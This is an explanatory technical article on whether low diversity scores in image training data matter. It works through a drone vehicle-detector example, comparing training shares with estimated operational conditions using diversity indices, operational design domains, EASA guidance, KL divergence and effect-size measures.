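# Judging whether an imbalance in training data is a real risk by comparing it with operational conditions

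## What a diversity score measures, and the rule for judging a low one

Computer-vision systems learn to recognise objects from large collections of labelled images. A well-kept dataset also records the circumstances of each image, such as the time of day, terrain, season or sensor. Each of these properties is a condition factor, and the training distribution is the share of training images taken under each condition. Those shares are rarely even, because most images from a collection campaign are taken in the same place, in the same season and during the same working hours. Dataset-auditing software measures the unevenness one factor at a time and gives each factor a diversity score between 0 and 1, where 1 means a perfectly even spread.

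Suppose a detector has to find vehicles in drone images, and its training set has 10,000 images. By lighting, 95% of the images show day, 4% dusk and 1% night. By terrain, 90% show desert, 8% scrub and 2% urban areas, and none shows snow. All 100 night images show desert. An audit flags both factors for low diversity, so the head of the project has to decide whether to pay for night flights, trips to other terrain and labelling. The answer depends on where and when the drone will fly, which can't be determined from the training images.

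One tool that produces such scores is DataEval (2026), an open-source Python library for data scientists, developers and test and evaluation engineers. According to DataEval's guide for these engineers, they are typically third parties who did not build the model and who check whether a system meets its requirements and suits its intended use. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) of the US Department of Defense funds the work. CDAO's briefing slides, *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), list the research company ARiA as developer of the dataset analysis library in JATIC, a programme that supplies common AI testing tools to the armed services. The slides also list a lack of domain knowledge among the department's AI testers as a key problem. Some of the people reading a diversity score will therefore have little experience to help them judge whether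 it matters.

### Two formulas for evenness

DataEval's *Diversity* gives two versions of the score, both of which come from ecology. Write pᵢ for the share of images that have the i-th value of a factor, and N for the number of different values in the data. The inverse Simpson index is

d = 1 / (N Σ pᵢ²)

With an even spread every share equals 1/N, the squares add up to 1/N, and d is 1. If practically all images have the same value, the squares add up to 1 and d sinks to 1/N. That floor moves with the number of values (it is 0.5 for a factor with two), so the software rescales the index to run from 0 to 1:

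d′ = (dN − 1) / (N − 1)

For lighting, the squares of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 add up to 0.9042, so d is 1 / (3 × 0.9042), or 0.369, and d′ is about 0.05.

The second version is the normalized Shannon entropy,

h = −(1 / log N) Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy measures how uncertain the lighting of a randomly picked image is, and its maximum is log N. For lighting, the entropy is 0.224 (in natural logarithms) and the maximum is 1.099, so h is about 0.20. The two results differ because squaring lets the largest share dominate, while entropy gives the small categories more weight.

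| Condition factor | Shares in the training data | Rescaled inverse Simpson | Normalized Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 95% day, 4% dusk, 1% night | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Terrain | 90% desert, 8% scrub, 2% urban | 0.11 | 0.34 |

By default, DataEval uses the Simpson version and flags every factor that scores 0.5 or less. This cut-off is strict enough to flag a dataset with two-thirds of its images from daylight and a sixth each from dusk and night, which scores exactly 0.5.

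Both formulas compare the data with a uniform spread. For the Simpson index a little algebra makes this plain:

Σ pᵢ² = 1/N + Σ (pᵢ − 1/N)²

The last term is the squared distance between the actual shares and equal shares, and for a given N, the score depends only on that distance. Entropy likewise reaches its maximum only when all shares are equal. So the standard behind the 0.05 is a hypothetical operation that does a third of its flying by day, a third at dusk and a third at night. Hardly any real operation flies like that, if only because dusk is short at most latitudes.

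The formulas do not take into account which value holds which share, so a training set with 95% night, 4% dusk and 1% day also scores 0.05, though it would suit a drone that flies mostly at night. They also leave out values that never occur, so a set of 5,000 day images and 5,000 dusk images, with no night at all, scores a perfect 1. Similarly, snow does not count towards N, and its absence does not lower the terrain score. If the team added a single snow image, N would rise from 3 to 4 and the terrain score would drop from 0.11 to 0.07, although the dataset would now contain a condition it lacked before.

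The score also depends on how people record a factor. Merging dusk and night into a single "low light" value doubles the lighting score to about 0.10 with no change in the images. In DataEval's beginner tutorial *Identify bias and correlations*, the cat images score low on pose because most had no recorded pose and defaulted to "Unspecified", although the photographs show cats facing every way. Recording errors like this are worth ruling out before planning a collection campaign.

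### Diversity, balance, coverage and representativeness

People use "diversity" to mean several things. *Position* (Zhao, 2024) examines its use across 135 image and text datasets and treats it as a value-laden term that dataset makers should define and measure before they claim it. The score above measures only the evenness of one factor. Three related properties are easy to confuse with it.

Balance concerns the relation between a condition factor and the class label. DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage* measures it with mutual information, the amount by which knowing the factor M reduces uncertainty about the label Y:

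I(Y; M) = Σ P(y, m) log [ P(y, m) / (P(y) P(m)) ]

For categorical factors, the software divides this by the smaller of the two entropies, so that 0 means independence and 1 means that one variable determines the other. Unlike a diversity score, this score is worse when it is higher. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of summer and winter images, but every summer image shows a truck and every winter image a car. Season then has a diversity of 1, and its dependence on the label is also 1. A model could learn to tell the two vehicles apart by the snow on the ground, which would fail when a truck appears in snow. The drone's lighting data could have the opposite fault. Lighting scores only 0.05 on diversity, but it has no dependence on the label if the mix of vehicles is the same by day, at dusk and at night.

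Coverage is whether each relevant condition, or combination of conditions, appears in the data at all, whatever its share. The drone's three kinds of light and four kinds of terrain make twelve combinations. At least five have no images: night over scrub, night over urban areas, and snow in any light. A score computed separately for light and terrain cannot show that all the night images come from the desert.

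DataEval's coverage tool works on the images themselves. A pre-trained network turns each image into a list of numbers, which is a point in an embedding space, and the tool looks for points with few neighbours. The number of images is a poor guide to coverage. According to DataEval's documentation, 100,000 images from one afternoon at one location may cover the operational conditions far worse than 5,000 images gathered across varied times, sensors and places. The documentation also gives the example of a vehicle dataset from three campaigns, all in daylight, over urban, suburban and rural ground. The coverage analysis finds no gaps within those three conditions, but it would not reveal that night is missing, so somebody has to supply the list of relevant conditions from outside the data.

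Representativeness is the match between the data and the setting in which the system will work. In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) collected the meanings that researchers attach to "representative sample" and found two that conflict. In one, the sample is a miniature of the population, with every subgroup in its true proportion. In the other, the sample contains something from every relevant subgroup, in any proportion, which amounts to coverage. If the drone will do 95% of its flying by day, 4% at dusk and 1% at night, its lighting data match those proportions but still score 0.05. An evenly split dataset would score 1, even though its proportions would be far from those of the drone's operations.

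A training set that matches the proportions of operational conditions can still have too few examples of rare conditions to learn from. If one flight in 10,000 crosses snow, a matching set of 10,000 images contains about one image of snow.

A team can calculate diversity with either formula without knowing anything about operations, but it needs that knowledge to claim that its data are a miniature of operations. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population without knowing the population's distribution. For the drone, the population is every scene it will meet in use. The operational distribution is the share of those scenes in which each condition occurs, and a team has to estimate it from plans, records or trial flights.

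Some experimental evidence suggests that comparing a dataset with a reference is more informative than measuring its evenness alone. Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, trained classifiers to find collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. They built five training sets from a collection of 108,076 images: the full collection, women only, men only, and each of two scanners alone. They then checked whether various diversity measures ranked the five sets in the same order as the resulting models' performance. Measures computed from the dataset's images or metadata alone matched that order poorly, with rank correlations of 0.4 at most. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the dataset with a reference set, did better.

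The result is in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence. The rank correlation uses only five training sets, which also differ in size, and the metadata measure was an average similarity between patients rather than a Simpson or Shannon score.

### Distribution shift and the held-out test

DataEval uses "distribution shift" to mean the gap between the training distribution and the operational distribution. Developers routinely hold out part of their data, train on the rest and measure the model's performance on the held-out part. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training images, but it doesn't catch distribution shift, because the held-out images come from the same collection and contain each kind of image in the same proportions.

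Say the drone team holds out 2,000 of its 10,000 images at random. About 1,900 will show day, 80 dusk and 20 night, with all 20 over desert. Suppose, for illustration, that the detector finds 96% of vehicles by day, 80% at dusk and 40% at night, and that images contain equally many vehicles in every light. The test result is then

0.95 × 96% + 0.04 × 80% + 0.01 × 40% = 94.8%

Now the drone goes to a unit that flies 60% of its missions by day, 10% at dusk and 30% at night. The same detector, with the same ability in each light, finds

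0.60 × 96% + 0.10 × 80% + 0.30 × 40% = 77.6%

The test result was correct for the conditions in which the team collected its images. Even the second figure is optimistic if some of the night missions pass over towns, because the 40% comes from 20 pictures of desert. The test contains no images of towns at night or of snow, so it provides no estimate for those conditions.

Making the dataset a better sample of its own source does not help when operational conditions differ from that source. *Predictive Representativity* (2025), a study of racial bias in skin cancer detection, states that even a perfect fit to one population does not show how a model will perform in a different one. DataEval's documentation cites Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, who showed in 2011 that image classifiers trained on one widely used benchmark did well on that benchmark and poorly on others. For this reason,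 DataEval's guide for test engineers includes a check of whether the test images reflect the target conditions, including sensor types, camera angles, weather and lighting. A test set that merely resembles the training set would fail that check whenever the training set does.

### The rule and its order of steps

DataEval's *Acting on Results*, the documentation page on what to do with a finding, opens by describing the software's results as "diagnostic outputs, not decisions". For a low diversity score, it advises the team to identify the values that have too few images and collect more of them. If the team can't collect more, it should document the low diversity as a known limitation and compare it with the conditions it expects in operation. If operations will be just as uneven in that factor, the imbalance "may not matter", as with a system that will only ever see daylight and desert.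 If operations are "more diverse" than the training data, the developers call the imbalance "a real risk".

Under this rule, the same score of 0.05 may be acceptable for one drone operation and a real risk for another. If the drone only patrols a desert road by day, its operations have the same imbalance as its training data, and the team may be able to leave the dataset alone. If the drone also flies over towns at night, the low score is a real risk, and the team should collect night images there. If the team can't get permission for those flights, it has to document the gap and not use the detector over towns at night.

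As written, the rule calls for a comparison with operational conditions only after collecting more data has proved impossible. A team on a budget would want to make the comparison first, because it shows whether there is anything worth collecting. A later passage in DataEval's *Acting on Results* supports that order. It recommends measuring the divergence between the training set and a sample of expected operational data before a model enters service, which it says is when a gap is cheapest to close.

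The other detail is the phrase "more diverse". The documentation's example of daylight and desert shows that the same values have to dominate in the training data and in operations. Comparing only the two diversity scores can mislead. If a drone flies 95% of its missions at night, its operations have the same score as the training data, 0.05, but it would spend nearly all its time in a condition that makes up 1% of the images.

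The rule is a short passage of user guidance, and DataEval's developers cite no experiment to support it. Their advice to beginners sounds different. In the tutorial with the cat photographs, which uses 5,717 images from the computer-vision competition dataset PASCAL VOC 2012, they single out factors that score between 0.1 and 0.4 and tell the reader to even out the sampling by adding or removing data. They don't mention operational conditions at that step, but they do in a remark on the large number of people in the images and in the conclusion, where they warn of poor performance if the dataset's biases do not match those in operational data.

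checkmaite's *dataeval Bias Tutorial*, written for a testing framework that runs DataEval's tools, repeats the band from 0.1 to 0.4. It adds that below 0.1 the imbalance is so heavy that any problem should be immediately obvious, and that some such scores are harmless, as when all images have the same size. By these numbers the drone's terrain score of 0.11 calls for evening out, while the lighting score of 0.05 is a matter for common sense. Switch to the Shannon version and lighting, at 0.20, falls inside the band as well. Thresholds that move a factor from one treatment to another with the choice of formula can only be rules of thumb for where to look first.

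The two pieces of advice are compatible because they apply to different states of knowledge. The tutorial uses a competition dataset, which isn't tied to a real operation, so there are no operational conditions to compare its images with. An even spread is then a defensible default, since it gives every recorded condition a fair number of examples. Once a team knows where its system will work, the fuller rule applies, and the dataset is compared with the operational distribution instead of an even spread.

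Removing images to even out the lighting in the drone's training data would discard 9,700 of the 10,000 and leave 100 for each lighting condition. Adding images instead would be expensive, because the team would need 9,100 new dusk images and 9,400 new night images. For the daytime desert patrol, most of that money would be wasted. It might be wasted for the unit that flies over towns at night too, because the team could collect all 18,500 images in the desert, bring the lighting score to 1, and still have no pictures of towns at night.

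## Describing the conditions a system will meet in operation

The drone team needs a description of where and when the drone will fly before it can choose between night flights over desert, night flights over towns and no new flights. Engineers usually start from an operational design domain (ODD), a written statement of the conditions in which a system should work. The idea became prominent in automated driving, where an ODD may restrict a car to certain roads, weather and times of day. To turn an ODD into an operational distribution, the team chooses the condition factors, sets the range of each one, and estimates how often each value will occur.

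### Factors, ranges and shares

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes the first two steps in its concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024). Developers first define the operational domain of the whole product, together with a concept of operations, which describes who will use the system, for what tasks and in which scenarios, including those in which the system performs badly. They then refine that domain into an operational design domain (ODD) for the machine-learning component. The ODD may be narrower than the product's domain. For example, a drone might be allowed to fly in any light, while the ODD of its vehicle detector covers only day and dusk.

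The refinement can add factors that matter to a camera, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. Some ranges depend on each other. For example, the drone's ODD might permit night flights and flights over towns, but not night flights over towns. It might also include snow only from November to March. EASA wants experts in both the surrounding system and the machine-learning component to review the factors, ranges and dependencies.

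How finely to divide a factor depends on the detector. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, suggests dividing until the system is equally likely to fail on any sample within a class. "Night" is too coarse by this standard if the detector finds most vehicles under street lamps and few in a moonless desert. The team would then need two values for night and would have to relabel its training images to match. Wiesbrock concedes that dividing systematically in this way is hardly possible with realistic resources, and recommends making the model as fine as the team can manage.

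Even a careful list of permitted conditions is not yet a distribution. An ODD that permits day, dusk and night over desert, scrub, urban areas and snow covers all three of these operations:

| Operation | Light | Terrain |
|---|---|---|
| A: patrols along a desert road | 96% day, 4% dusk, no night | 92% desert, 8% scrub |
| B: flights at all hours over a mixed region | 55% day, 10% dusk, 35% night | 40% desert, 30% scrub, 20% urban, 10% snow |
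| C: more flights like those that produced the training images | 95% day, 4% dusk, 1% night | 90% desert, 8% scrub, 2% urban |

The illustrative detector finds 96% of vehicles by day, 80% at dusk and 40% at night. Based on light alone, it would find 95.4% of vehicles in operation A, 94.8% in C and 74.8% in B.

Wiesbrock gives a similar example with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while a tester with the opposite mix measures 86%. Germany has roughly three dogs for every four cats, so a customer there would see 90.7%. Both testers included cats and dogs, but their results were wrong for Germany because neither used the German ratio.

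The limits of the operating conditions are enough for some purposes, such as deciding whether a particular flight may go ahead. To judge an imbalance in the training data, the team also needs to know what share of operation each condition accounts for.

A share also needs a unit. Suppose each of A's patrols lasts five hours and ends twelve minutes after sunset. Dusk then takes up 4% of the flight time, although every patrol includes some dusk. Flight time is the better unit here because the camera takes images throughout the flight and the training shares are also measured in images. If traffic thins out after sunset, the drone will meet less than 4% of its vehicles at dusk.

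### Where the shares come from

At the German Aerospace Center (DLR), Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, set out an order in which to look for the distribution of each ODD parameter:

1. Use real operational data, if representative data exist.
2. Failing that, use data from a representative reference simulation.
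3. Failing that, make a physically motivated assumption, such as a uniform or normal distribution.
4. Failing that, rely on expert knowledge or existing standards.
5. If none of these is available, mark the parameter "undefined" and investigate further.

Developers record the source and their reasons in every case. The last entry, "undefined", leaves the question open when nobody knows, for example, how often a customer will fly over towns. Without it, the team might fill the gap with the 2% from its training data, and the training data would then appear to match operations perfectly.

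Stefani and colleagues demonstrated the method on neural networks that advise pilots how to avoid a collision. Because suitable operational data take a long time to obtain, they used expert knowledge and engineering assumptions, which rank low on their own list. They assumed a uniform distribution for the time left until two aircraft are closest, since that time runs down steadily and a recorder samples it at a fixed rate. For vertical speed they assumed a normal distribution, because aircraft mostly climb or descend at stable rates and only rarely at extreme ones. They acknowledge that some of the mismatches they found are partly due to target distributions that were broader than real encounters. A badly chosen target can make adequate data look poor or poor data look adequate.

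For the drone, mission logs are the most direct source. A log with times and positions gives the share of flight time in each light and over each terrain, and it includes the delays and detours that are missing from any plan. Logs are weak on rare conditions, however. If 40 independent flights met no snow, the true share of flights with snow could still be about 7%, which is the upper 95% confidence limit:

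1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.07

With 300 flights, the limit falls to 1%, but only if the flights are a fair sample of the year. Flights made only in June don't show what conditions will be like in January.

A simple calculation can also predict the conditions of a new operation better than logs from an old one. The height of the sun follows from the date, time and position, so the team can work out the shares of day, dusk and night from a flight schedule. A common definition of dusk is civil twilight, which ends when the sun is six degrees below the horizon. The team has to apply the same definition to its training images, which is easy if the time and place of each image were recorded. If people labelled the images by eye, their "dusk" may differ from the one used in the calculation.

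EASA mentions meteorological office data as an example of an external source for weather. Several years of records show how many days in each month had snow on the ground, fog or dust. The worst year is worth keeping as well as the average. The weather station's distance from the route is also worth checking, because a station in a valley may have little snow while the surrounding hills are covered.

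Land-cover maps made from satellite images show which ground is bare, shrubby or built up. The team can lay the planned routes over such a map and add up the flight time over each type of ground. Each type's share of the region's area is a poor substitute for its share of flight time. In operation B, towns might cover 3% of the region but take up 20% of the flight time, because that is where the vehicles are. Map classes rarely match a dataset's own labels, so someone has to decide, for example, which classes count as scrub. A map of permanent snow and ice will also miss ground that is snow-covered for only three months of the year, so the team needs weather records to account for it.

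### Combinations of conditions, and two proposals from 2026

Separate estimates for light and terrain don't show how often a particular combination of them occurs. In operation B, 35% of the flight time is at night and 20% is over towns. If light and terrain are independent, 7% of the flight time is over towns at night (0.35 × 0.20). The share is zero if the drone flies over towns only by day, and 20% if it does so only at night. The training set has no images of towns at night, so the team would want to know which of these figures is closest to the truth.

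Wiesbrock's proposal addresses this problem by adding probabilities to the ODD. The modeller lists the things that can occur in the system's surroundings and their properties, then enters the overall share of each property value. The modeller also enters dependencies as separate functions, for example that summer is warmer than winter. Algorithms then use the shares and dependencies to compute a joint distribution as a Bayesian network, a graph of conditional probabilities. Entering those probabilities by hand for every combination soon becomes unmanageable, because adding a single value changes many of them.

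Wiesbrock works through an example for automatic trains and reports earlier experiments in which even rough statistical models did significantly better than combinatorial testing, which covers combinations of conditions regardless of how often they occur. The method helps a team combine its estimates of the overall shares for light and terrain, but those estimates have to come from logs, schedules and maps.

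A second DLR paper goes in the other direction and derives the ODD from collected data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat every recorded condition as a point in a space of continuous parameters, which for the drone could include sun height and altitude. Around each point they place a bell-shaped function αᵢ, which is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine the functions into

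α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x))

A new condition x belongs to the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold. Christensen and colleagues set the threshold using held-out data and a documented allowance for wrongly excluded conditions. If the developers also have examples of conditions that do not belong, the procedure narrows the responsible functions until α for those examples is well below the threshold. This procedure improves on a list written by experts because it derives dependencies between parameters from the data. A combination that never occurred tends to fall outside the ODD because it has no data points nearby.

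The resulting ODD shows the limits of the operating conditions, but not how often each condition occurs. Before placing the functions, the procedure merges records that are practically identical, and the number merged does not affect the ODD's shape. One night flight therefore produces the same ODD as a thousand night flights through the same conditions. Christensen and colleagues keep the counts as separate evidence, and a team could use them to calculate each condition's share.

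The choice of data matters even more, and the records have to come from operations. If the drone team applied the method to its own training images, it would have no basis for including snow or towns at night in the ODD, and the training data would almost automatically cover the ODD.

### What European aviation guidance asks for

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA expects developers to define the parameters of the operational design domain (ODD), set requirements for how complete and representative their data must be, collect data according to the ODD, and verify the result. Completeness is similar to coverage, and one check EASA suggests is to divide the ODD into cells and count the data points in each.

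For representativeness, EASA wants developers to verify that data are "uniformly (according to the right distribution) and independently sampled from the input space". Without the words in parentheses, a reader could take an even spread as the goal. Stefani and colleagues interpret the requirement as a match with the distribution prescribed for the input space, and they note that EASA sets no numerical thresholds for it.

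EASA names getting reliable information about the distributions as one of the major obstacles to assessing completeness, and it expects this to require extensive expert judgment case by case. It also warns that simple factors such as time of day or image brightness may describe images too shallowly, since nobody can codify every possible background. For example, a drone dataset could match operation B in light and terrain and still lack the car parks, market stalls and corrugated roofs of the towns the drone will fly over.

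The concept paper is guidance, and EASA does not present it as definitive. It also leaves the choice of tools and processes to developers, as *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes. Binding rules are on the way. In Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, EASA responded to the EU's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. In Halldale's trade article *Navigating the Runway*, EASA said that organisations will have to state where and how an AI system is meant to operate, and that its training, validation and test data must all reflect those conditions. A second proposal, planned for 2026 according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), will link this general framework to existing aviation rules.

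EASA (2026) still described the specifications as a proposal in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026. It also mentioned a proposed third issue of the concept paper, published on 3 June and open for comments until 12 August. EASA suggested that authorities ask applicants, among other questions, where the boundaries of the operational domain lie and what the system should not be used for. These questions also suit the drone, even if it belongs to an armed force and so falls outside EASA's civil aviation rules.

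EASA leaves much of the detail, including the definition of ODD parameters, to industry standards. The main candidate is ED-324/ARP6983, a joint document by two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, on the development and assurance of aeronautical systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the same month, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. As of December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. Supporting information and use cases have a target of 30 June 2027. A team that writes an ODD now can follow the concept paper, but it has no final standard to cite.

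### "It will always be daylight"

A project leader who sees the lighting score of 0.05 may answer that the drone will only fly by day. This is nearly true of Operation A, whose patrols land twelve minutes after sunset in every season and so never fly at night if they keep to schedule.

Suppose a drone patrol at 35° north takes off an hour late in midwinter. Civil twilight there lasts about 28 minutes, so the drone spends the last 44 minutes of its five-hour flight in the dark. If one patrol in twenty is this late, night makes up 0.7% of midwinter flight time. That is a small share, but only 1% of the training images were taken at night, so the project leader can't dismiss the night images as irrelevant to the operation.

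Winter weakens the claim more when the schedule follows the clock instead of the sun. The next table shows a five-hour patrol meant to run from 12:30 to 17:30 solar time, in which the sun is highest at noon.

| Patrol | Day | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midsummer, 35° north | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Midwinter, 35° north | 88% | 9% | 3% |
| Midwinter, 35° north, one hour late | 68% | 9% | 23% |
| Midwinter, 52° north | 67% | 14% | 19% |

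A team that planned the operation in June would have found no darkness. The last row shows the same schedule moved to a region further north, where a fifth of the patrol is in darkness even when everything goes to plan.

A new region can change the weather and terrain just as much. A 2020 analysis of one driving dataset found snow in 0.3% of the images from Northern California and in 10% of those from New York. A team that estimated its snow share in one place and operated in the other would be wrong by a factor of more than thirty. An equal mix of the two gives about 5%, which is wrong for both. The percentages depend partly on when people recorded the images, so they are not climate statistics, but they show that one region's share may be a poor estimate for another.

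A second customer is harder to anticipate, because developers can't predict one from an almanac or weather records. If the developer sells the same detector to a unit that flies operation B, the share of night flying rises from zero to 35%. The claim about daylight would still be true of operation A, so it is safer to attach such a claim to a named operation than to the detector.

The claim is also stronger if something enforces it. A rule that patrols must take off at least five hours before sunset would keep A from flying in the dark, as long as its flights do not overrun, and the mission logs would show whether crews follow it. Someone still has to watch for changes in operating conditions after the system enters service.

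### Several scenarios and a worst case

Most estimates of operational shares are uncertain, so the team should work with a range. For operation B, suppose that the customer expects 35% night but that the logs of similar units vary between 25% and 45%. With dusk fixed at 10% and day making up the rest, the illustrative detector finds these shares of vehicles:

- with 25% night, 80.4%
- with 35% night, 74.8%
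- with 45% night, 69.2%

If the customer requires a 70% detection rate, the detector passes on the central estimate but fails in the worst case. Each ten-point increase in the night share lowers the detection rate by 5.6 points. The team can use this figure to decide whether a better estimate of the night share is worth paying for.

Averaging over very different scenarios is less helpful. Suppose the team sees a 90% chance that the drone will fly operation A and a 10% chance that it will fly B. The weighted average has 3.5% night conditions and a detection rate of 93.3%, but neither customer would get that rate. The operator of A would get 95.4% and the operator of B 74.8%. An average makes sense when one system will meet that mixture of conditions, as when a fleet serves both customers and only the total matters. When the team doesn't know which operation will take place, it should assess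 A and B separately.

The worst case needs a limit too, or it will justify any amount of data collection. At 100% night the detector would find only 40% of vehicles, but that matters only if the customer might fly entirely at night. The highest night share in any month of the logs is a more defensible limit. The overall share of each condition also limits any combination that includes it. In operation B, night flying over towns can't exceed 20% of flight time, because the drone spends no more than that over towns.

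## Comparing the training data with operational conditions

Once the drone team has estimated the shares for operations A and B, it can compare them with the shares in its training data. The safest order is to look first for operational conditions with no training images, then compare the shares of the other conditions, and finally check combinations of factors. A team that starts with the shares may overlook a condition with no images, because most formulas for comparing shares either fail when a category is empty or average it with the others.

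### Operational conditions with no training images

First, for each condition factor, the team lists every value that occurs in operation and counts the training images with that value. The list has to come from the operational conditions because one drawn from the training data would omit snow. Operation A needs day, dusk, desert and scrub, of which dusk has the fewest images (400). Operation B also needs night (100 images), urban areas (200) and snow (none). Snow is therefore a missing condition for B but not for A.

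A single image of a condition is rarely enough. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, point out that many faults in conventional software show up as soon as one test contains the combination of inputs that triggers them. A model, however, learns through repetition, so one picture of snow may have no noticeable effect on it. Their pilot experiments do not establish a minimum number of examples. Uneven frequencies sometimes raised performance and sometimes lowered it, and more data did not always remove the effect.

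The team can still choose a working minimum and treat any condition below it as nearly missing. It should count flights as well as images, because 100 night images from a single flight may all show the same stretch of road.

### The density ratio and the Kullback-Leibler divergence

The density ratio of a condition x is its operational share P(x) divided by its training share Q(x):

w(x) = P(x) / Q(x)

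A ratio of 1 means the condition is as common in training as in operation. A higher ratio means it is more common in operation.

| Condition | Training share | Share in A | Ratio for A | Share in B | Ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 95% | 96% | 1.01 | 55% | 0.58 |
| Dusk | 4% | 4% | 1 | 10% | 2.5 |
| Night | 1% | 0% | 0 | 35% | 35 |
| Desert | 90% | 92% | 1.02 | 40% | 0.44 |
| Scrub | 8% | 8% | 1 | 30% | 3.75 |
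| Urban | 2% | 0% | 0 | 20% | 10 |
| Snow | 0% | 0% | undefined | 10% | infinite |

For operation A, the ratio is close to 1 for every condition that the drone will meet, so the training data and the operation have nearly the same imbalance. For B, night is 35 times as common in operation as in training. The ratio does not depend on the size of the dataset. A dataset of 10 million images with the same proportions would have 100,000 night images, which might well be enough, but its ratio would still be 35. The team therefore needs to consider the number of images as well as the ratio.

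The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence turns the ratios for one factor into a single number:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [ P(x) / Q(x) ]

This is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the conditions of operation. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, only day contributes to the lighting divergence for A:

0.96 × ln(0.96 / 0.95) = 0.01

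For B, the contributions of day, dusk and night are

−0.301 + 0.092 + 1.244 = 1.035

or about 1.04, nearly all of it from night.

The order of the distributions matters because D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) differ. With operations first, a condition that is common in operation but rare in training adds a lot to the divergence, while surplus training images add little. With training first, the lighting divergence for B falls to 0.45, and for A it becomes infinite because the training data include night and A does not. The harmless case, A, would then look worse than the risky one, B. Checking which distribution a software function takes first helps avoid this error, which is easy to miss for B because 0.45 is a plausible value.

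The operational shares are estimates, so *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) gives the result of such a comparison as an interval. The method counts how often each category occurs in a sample of real operation, combines the counts with a range of prior assumptions, and reports the lowest and highest distances that result. A wide interval suggests that the team needs more operational data.

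Based on the logs of similar units, the night share for operation B is between 25% and 45%, which gives a lighting divergence between 0.65 and 1.47. The mismatch is large at both ends of this range, so the team can conclude without waiting for better logs that night is too rare in its training data.

### An empty category and the choice of a floor

In operation B, snow has a share of 10% and a training share of zero, so its density ratio and the whole terrain divergence are infinite. That result is correct as a warning, but it can't show whether the other terrain improves after a new collection campaign. A common remedy is to give each empty category a small artificial share, the floor, and scale the shares to add up to 1 again. The result then depends on the floor:

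| Floor for snow | Terrain divergence for B |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.22 |
| 1 in a million | 1.68 |
| 1 in a billion | 2.37 |

Each tenfold reduction of the floor adds 0.23 to the terrain divergence, even though the dataset stays the same. In a set of 10,000 images, a floor of one in a million equals a hundredth of an image. Two terrain divergences are comparable only if the team used the same floor for both.

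A floor can also hide a condition missing from the training data. If snow made up 0.1% of flight time, then with a floor of one in a million it would add only 0.007 to the divergence. The team would still have no evidence that the detector works over snow, so missing conditions should be listed separately.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use two measures that need no floor. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, and it runs from 0 to 1. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, which is above zero wherever either distribution is. For terrain in operation B, the total variation distance is 0.50 and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.16, where the maximum divergence is 0.69. Neither number is enough to tell whether a terrain is missing. If all the snow flights went to towns instead, the total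 variation distance would still be 0.50.

### Significance tests and effect sizes with 1.97 million rows

An engineer might prefer a statistical test with a clear pass or fail. The chi-squared test compares the observed count Oᵢ in each category with the count n pᵢ that a target distribution predicts for n samples:

χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − n pᵢ)² / (n pᵢ)

If the shares stay the same, χ² grows in proportion to the number of images, n. Suppose the operational shares of day, dusk and night are 95%, 4% and 1%, and the training shares are 94.9%, 4.1% and 1%. With 10,000 images, χ² is 0.26, far below the limit of 5.99 for three categories at the usual 5% level. With 1.97 million images, χ² is 51, so the test rejects the match even though a difference of 0.1 percentage points is too small to matter in practice.

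In DLR's study of collision avoidance, Stefani and colleagues had 1.97 million rows of values such as relative altitude, vertical speed and time to closest approach, all from simulated encounters between aircraft. The time to closest approach matched its uniform target almost perfectly, yet the test rejected it however many bins they used. With that many rows, the test rejects practically every real dataset, because none matches its target exactly.

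They therefore turned to measures of how large a mismatch is. One is the KL divergence, with the target first and a floor of one in a million, which in their data corresponds to about two rows. The other is Cramér's V, which removes the effect of sample size:

V = √(χ² / n)

EASA sets no thresholds for either measure, so they proposed their own:

| Rating | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
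| Excellent | below 0.05 | below 0.10 |
| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more |

These bands are rules of thumb. By the KL bands, the drone's training data are excellent for operation A (0.01 for lighting and 0.02 for terrain) and fail for B. Cramér's V for lighting in B is 0.81, which is also a fail. The team can't compute V for lighting in A until it sets aside the night images, because the formula would divide by an expected count of zero.

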